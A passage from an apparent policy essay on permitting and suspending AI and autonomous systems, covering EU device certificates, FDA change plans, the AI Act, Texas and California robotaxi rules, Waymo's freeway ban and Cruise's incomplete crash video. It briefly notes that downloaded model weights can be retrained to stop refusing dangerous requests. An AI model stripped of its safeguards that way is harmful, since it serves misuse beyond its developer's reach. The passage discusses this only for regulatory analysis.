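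The EU responded by postponing the deadlines. High-risk devices now have until December 2027 and medium-risk ones until December 2028, according to the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025). The EU has twice postponed the deadlines for laboratory tests, such as blood tests, and the last now falls in December 2029.

The five-year term only partly caused the queue. The 2017 rules also demanded more evidence, and replacing every old certificate would have created a queue even if the new ones never expired. But expiry made the queue a threat to patients, because a device without a valid certificate has to leave the market. The Commission also blames routine re-certification, which applies regardless of the device's risk or its maker's record and creates peaks of work that take reviewers away from new products.

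On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the general five-year limit on certificates. Notified bodies would "periodically review" them throughout their lifetime, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. They could still set an end date for good reason, and would continue risk-based reviews and audits, according to a UK government summary. This would move much of the burden from the maker to the reviewer, who would have to find a reason to act.

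The proposal isn't law yet. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that in June 2026 national governments broadly supported it but had not agreed a common position, and that several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. The European Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. It and the Council then have to agree on a final version, and the five-year limit stands until they do.

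The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organizations, warned on the day of the committee's vote that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The association has a conflict of interest because its members earn fees from those checks, but that doesn't make the warning wrong.

The best-known failure of this system suggests that what reviewers examine matters more than how often they check. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the company's business records or the implants, according to the European Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010, and more visits of the same kind would probably not have revealed it sooner.

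The EU's 2017 rules added unannounced audits on a fixed schedule. The Commission now argues that these audits add little for makers that consistently comply, and would rather hold them in response to signs of risk. That would save a lot of work, but PIP would have looked like a maker that consistently complied.

BEUC, a European consumer organization, suggests a compromise in *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The first certificate would last up to five years. After a successful re-assessment, it could become unlimited unless the notified body set another end date. The maker would have to prove its case a second time, with several years of data from real patients, but reviewers wouldn't have to keep repeating the assessment.

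Extending a permit because a product has performed well for five years would suit a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for a decade. It suits AI less well, because that record is weak evidence about software the developer replaced last month. For AI, the law needs to require a review when the product changes.

The Commission's proposal would also limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. At present, AI devices have to meet all of the Act's high-risk obligations, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. If they still had to after the general time limit on device certificates was removed, an AI device might need a new certificate every five years while an ordinary device would not.

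### A plan for changes, agreed in advance

The FDA normally requires a new 510(k) if a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to its intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets that test and records its reasons. Under a strict reading, a maker that retrains its software every few months could need a new application each time.

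In December 2022, Congress gave makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA published guidance on using it for AI two years later. A maker of software that detects diabetic eye disease might use it like this:

1. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software to read photographs from a new camera.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. This covers which data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version has to pass, and how it will release the update and tell users.
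3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. It can ask the maker to narrow the plan or tighten a test.
5. Once the device is cleared, the maker can carry out a planned change and run the tests. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application.
6. If the version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker wants to do something the plan doesn't cover, the ordinary rule applies.

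In effect, the FDA uses its judgement once to agree a checklist for one product, and the maker then applies it to each new version. This saves time for both, and the maker tests each version before releasing it. The weakness is that the FDA doesn't see the results before the new version reaches patients. A plan with a vague test or a low pass mark could let a worse product through several times.

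When a device with planned changes serves as the predicate for another device, Congress requires the FDA to compare the other device with the version from before those changes. One company's chain of updates therefore can't lower the standard for its competitors.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the developer settled in advance and described in the technical documentation.

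The Act's list of expected changes resembles the FDA's plan, but for many systems no outsider reviews it. The developer of a hiring program assesses its own system, so it writes the list, decides whether a later change was on it, and carries out the new assessment if the change is substantial. A developer could list "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" and argue that almost any update was foreseen. The system would still have to meet the Act's requirements, but the update wouldn't trigger a new assessment.

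The EU's definition is stronger where a notified body is involved, because an outsider has then read the plan. It also covers unexpected changes better than a list of specific changes does, since any kind of change can count if its effects are serious enough. California's list for robotaxis, for example, leaves out new software.

### Thirty days to update the paperwork

Texas requires a permit holder to update its documents within 30 days after "material information" in them changes. The documents don't describe the driving software, so a company could change the software to make every car brake later without notifying the state, as long as it still believed that its cars could obey traffic law.

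Even when the duty applies, the notice can arrive a month after the change, by which time a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 200 miles a day would have covered 6 million miles. The department then receives a new statement rather than a test result.

### Changes that nobody reports

The table compares how these rules would apply when an update changes a system's behaviour and when the system stays the same but the world around it changes.

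| | Update that alters behaviour | Change around an unchanged system |
|---|---|---|
| Texas duty to update documents | Only if it makes something in the documents out of date | Possibly, if a signed statement is no longer true |
| EU "substantial modification" | Yes, if unplanned and serious enough | No |
| FDA change plan | Yes, through tests before release | No |
| Expiry date | At the next renewal, if someone tests the current version | At the next renewal, if the tests use current conditions |

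The FDA's plan is the best of these at catching a harmful update, because the maker has to run tests whether or not it suspects a problem. The EU and Texas rules depend more on the company knowing what the update did. Suppose a robotaxi company improves how its cars merge onto highways, and the new version also passes cyclists more closely. Engineers who tested only the merging would have no reason to think anything else had changed. The FDA's approach could also miss this if the agreed tests included no cyclists.

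If an AI agent runs on another company's frontier model, that company can update the model while the agent's own code stays the same, so the agent's developer might not know about the update.

Changes in a system's surroundings are even harder for a permit to address. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the program was raising too many false alarms. Nobody had modified the program, so a rule about modifications would not have applied, and the hospital's staff had to notice the problem themselves.

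The Texas rule comes closest to covering such a case. If the state changed its traffic law and a company's cars couldn't comply, the company's statement that they could obey traffic law would become untrue, and the company would arguably have to update it. But the company would have to notice the problem and report itself.

People's knowledge of a system can also change. When researchers at Amazon found the weakness in Anthropic's models in June 2026, the models were no different from the day before. Neither a permit expiring that December nor one expiring in 2030 would have helped.

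A regulator could deal with slower changes by separating routine tests from full renewal. Every six months, the maker of the eye software could run it on recent photographs from 100 patients whom specialists had diagnosed with the disease. The software would miss about 13 cases if it still detected 87% of them, and about 23 if its detection rate had fallen to 77%. Requiring a full review after 19 or more misses would catch that fall about six times in seven, and would trigger an unnecessary review about one time in 20 if the rate had not fallen. The testing would cost far less than repeating the original trial of 900 patients, and reviewers could concentrate on the systems that had got worse.

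## Suspending or restricting a permit after problems appear

In the earlier table of 100 invented applications, six hazardous systems passed the fixed checklist and three passed case-by-case review with no deadline. Somebody has to find those systems later and take them out of service, and a state that uses the easier checklist has twice as many to find. Texas approves driverless vehicles on signed statements, so it has to rely on suspension to deal with many of the hazards that California's reviewers try to catch before approval.

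To stop a system already in use, a regulator first has to hear about the problem. The facts then have to meet a legal threshold, and the procedure has to be fast enough to prevent further harm. The regulator also needs powers short of full revocation, because an official whose only option is to close an entire taxi service will hesitate to act on a fault that appears on one kind of road.

### The Texas procedure, day by day

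Section 545.459 of the Texas Transportation Code first requires the department to determine that a vehicle "is not in safe operational condition" and that operating it on public roads endangers the public. The Legislature defined endangerment narrowly, as operation that has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. Under the state's Penal Code, that means roughly an injury that kills, creates a substantial risk of death, permanently disfigures someone or causes lasting loss of the use of part of the body.

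The department then sends the company a notice with its evidence and gives it a "reasonable period" to fix the problem. The law doesn't set a number of days, and it lets the department extend the period if the company asks. The table assumes that the period is 14 days, the company doesn't fix the problem, and both sides use all the time they have.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The department sends its notice |
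| 14 | The time to fix the problem runs out, and the department issues its decision |
| 24 | Last day for the company to ask the department to review the decision |
| 34 | Last day for the department to finish that review. If it upholds the decision, the suspension or restriction takes effect |
| 44 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 54 | Last day for the department to pass the request to the State Office of Administrative Hearings |
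| 94 | Last day for the hearing. If there has been none, the company gets its permission back automatically |

The vehicles can stay on the road until day 34. The department could finish its review in an afternoon, but it can't stop the company from waiting ten days to request one. If the company never requests a review, the decision becomes final on the 11th day.

The last row is close to deemed approval. If a company asks for a hearing and the hearings office, which the department doesn't control, is too backlogged to hold it in time, a vehicle that the department had found dangerous would go back on the road. The office only has to hold the hearing in time, though, and doesn't have to decide the case by then.

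A company can also end the process by fixing the problem, certifying the fix and explaining what it changed. If it does this before the deadline, the department has no grounds for a decision. If it does so later, the department must promptly lift the order. The law requires an actual fix as well as a certificate, so the department could still act if the certificate were false. But it would need evidence that the fix had failed, and the law doesn't require the company to supply test results.

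The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles has a separate power to suspend a company immediately over missing documents, and the company has no right to a contested-case hearing. The department may have hoped to use this power in emergencies, since its example of why it might need a document within five days was a vehicle that endangers the public. But a company could keep operating if it signed another statement that its cars can obey traffic law.

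The slow procedure makes sense for a truck with worn brakes. It gives the owner time to replace them, and it keeps an official who is hasty or wants to help a rival from putting the owner out of business. Software is a harder case because every car can have the same fault during the 34 days.

### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that his car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

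Waymo paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen trips into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo updated the software to handle construction and emergency closures better, and resumed freeway rides in late July.

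The update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. One officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down, and video of the incident spread widely.

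On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV noted that this had happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

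The order didn't affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. It also didn't stop freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car, and Waymo plans to continue them, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). These tests are a sensible way to collect the evidence the DMV now wants, since the specialist can take over if the car heads for the cones.

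Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated". It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Austin, while it reviewed its performance. Its surface-street service still provided more than half a million trips a week, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

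To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the roads where they are meant to drive. As of 18 November, the DMV had not given a date for a decision.

It may be hard to know when the problem is fixed. Suppose a fleet enters a closed work zone once every two weeks on average, and an update only halves that rate. There would be a 37% chance of a month (28 days) with no incident, so a quiet month would be weak evidence that the update had worked. Tests that send cars towards simulated closures would provide better evidence sooner.

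### Why California could act within a week

Like the Texas permit, California's permits have no end date, but the rules for withdrawing them are very different. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* normally requires 30 days' notice before a suspension, but lets the department suspend a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company has five days to ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime.

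| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| How the regulator hears of a problem | Complaints, police and news reports. The permit law requires no regular safety reports | The same, plus crash reports, quarterly data on mileage and stranded cars, and police notices |
| What it must find | An unsafe vehicle that has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to | An imminent hazard, or an unreasonable risk if it gives 30 days' notice |
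| When an order takes effect | On the final determination | Immediately, if there is an imminent hazard |
| Powers short of suspension | Restrictions on how the vehicle operates | Limits on fleet size, area, type of road, weather or hours, or a person in the car |
| What lifts the order | A fix and the company's certificate, or no hearing in time | Data that satisfies the department |

The work-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no crashes, so crash reports alone would not have revealed them. Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also demand information about an incident based on a credible report from the public or a video online.

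The DMV's power to restrict one type of road was probably as important as its speed. If it could only have suspended the whole permit, it would have had to choose between stopping hundreds of thousands of trips on streets where it had found no comparable problem and letting the freeway service continue. The Texas law also allows restrictions, so Texas could have written the same freeway ban, but the ban couldn't have taken effect that week.

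Quick restrictions can be mistaken too. Some passengers may drive themselves because a trip without freeways takes too long, and Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If the same were true on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But Waymo's figure covers all its driving without a person at the wheel, and it only recently started using freeways. A low average crash rate also doesn't address the particular danger to construction workers when a car drives through the barrier meant to protect them.

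### The same facts under Texas law

Texas would first have to decide whether a Waymo car that enters a work zone is in unsafe "operational condition". The legislature probably meant the phrase to include software, because the same section gives "specific adjustments made to the automated driving system" as an example of a correction. But the phrase sounds like it refers to mechanical condition, and on that reading a car with sound brakes and working sensors might pass.

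The injury test is harder. Nobody was hurt on Route 101, so the department would have to show that serious injury was *likely*. A car that hits a worker at freeway speed could easily kill them, but most trips into a work zone may end without hitting anyone. If one trip in 100 causes a serious injury, a single trip is very unlikely to cause one, but 100 trips have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

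The department would want to count the whole fleet, while Waymo would want to count only one car. The text partly supports Waymo, because it refers to the operation of "the vehicle" and to suspending the authorization "for the vehicle". But Texas issues one authorization to the company, and the department could reply that every car with the same software has the same defect. No court appears to have settled this. California's threshold is easier to meet, since Article 3.8 gives running a red light, whether or not anyone is hurt, as an example of an incident that may call for a quick answer from the company.

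If the department had passed both tests and sent its notice on 11 November, a freeway ban would have taken effect by 15 December at the latest on the timetable above. But Waymo might have avoided a ban by certifying new software, as it could have done in July, before the incidents that showed the first fix was inadequate. It might even have certified the pause, because the law accepts "operational measures" as part of an explanation. The section does not clearly require the department's consent before a company ends such a pause.

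Waymo stopped driving on Austin's freeways without a reported order from Texas. It had good reason to stop everywhere, since another incident in Texas would have hurt its case in California. Austin's drivers and road workers therefore got some protection from a California regulator. A company that operated only in Texas would not have had the same reason to stop.

### Cruise and the rest of the video

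A regulator can act quickly only if it knows what happened, and the company often has the best evidence. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with the DMV the next day. The DMV said that the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that its staff had planned to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging.

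The DMV received the full footage on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October. Its two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Driverless cars that might do the same thing therefore stayed in service for 22 days after the crash, and the department did not have the full video for the first 11. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, much as Waymo later did with freeway rides. Cruise never got the permits back, and the California State Assembly still listed both as lost in June 2026. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

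Even by Cruise's own account, the regulator had to notice the worst part of the crash on a video that might not play properly, without help from the people showing it. If Cruise had been required to describe in writing everything from the first impact until rescuers arrived, an omission would have been much harder to explain.

The California DMV can now suspend a permit, after notice, for misleading information in any submission, and can still suspend one immediately for misrepresentations about safety. It can ask for video and sensor data after a crash, but it only requires cars to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. That requirement would not cover the dragging, which happened after the collision. The department can ask for later footage, but will get it only if the company has kept it.

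Evidence from third parties helps for the same reason. A driver filmed the Waymo car at the traffic break, so the DMV didn't have to rely on the company to learn what had happened. Bystanders can't film an AI agent working inside a company's computer system, so a regulator may have to rely on the developer's account of a failure unless the permit requires logs that the developer can't edit.

### What nobody can recall

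Waymo can take its cars off the freeway with an instruction to the fleet. Under Article 3.8, California requires a company to certify in advance that it will direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message. Anthropic could similarly switch off Fable 5 when the Commerce Department imposed export controls, because customers used the model on servers that the company could control.

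Some products are hard to withdraw. DePuy could stop selling the ASR hip, but tens of thousands of patients already had one, and removing it meant another operation. A hospital may have rebuilt its work around an AI system and have no staff ready to take over when it stops. An AI agent may also have already sent money or deleted files, and suspending its permit would prevent further mistakes but not reverse those actions.

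A suspension is hardest to enforce once a model's weights have been published. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already made copies, which could themselves be copied. A regulator can still order websites to remove a file or forbid companies to use it, which would keep the model out of most businesses but would not stop a criminal who already had a copy. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have the same limit, however quickly the Commerce Secretary issued them.

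This changes how much a check before release is worth. Suppose testers miss a model's dangerous ability, criminals misuse it at a steady rate, and researchers discover the problem after 30 days. If the developer hosts the model and switches it off then, the public faces 30 days of misuse. If the weights are public and the model stays useful to criminals for three years, the public faces about 1,100 days, or roughly 36 times as much. A review that would be too slow or expensive for the hosted model could easily be justified for the published one. The federal framework therefore excludes open models even though there is a stronger case for reviewing them than hosted ones.

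The check on a model with downloadable weights also has to cover what the model can do after a skilled person has tried to remove its safeguards. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, often at little cost, and the developer can't repair the public copies afterwards. A developer that hosts a model can still refuse such requests, watch for misuse and tighten its safeguards later.

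A permit law could require separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights. A developer might first offer the model on its own servers for six months, logging serious misuse, and then apply to publish the weights. Officials reviewing that application would have a record of how people had used the model. The record could still miss abilities that appear only after retraining, so it would supplement testing.

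The delay would hold back independent researchers, who use open weights to study how models work and to find faults that a developer has missed, and small companies that can't afford to train their own models. Refusing publication would also achieve little if anyone could already download an equally capable model from another country. An official would have to compare the new model with those already available and be fairly sure of the conclusion before approving publication, because the regulator couldn't enforce any later decision against every copy.
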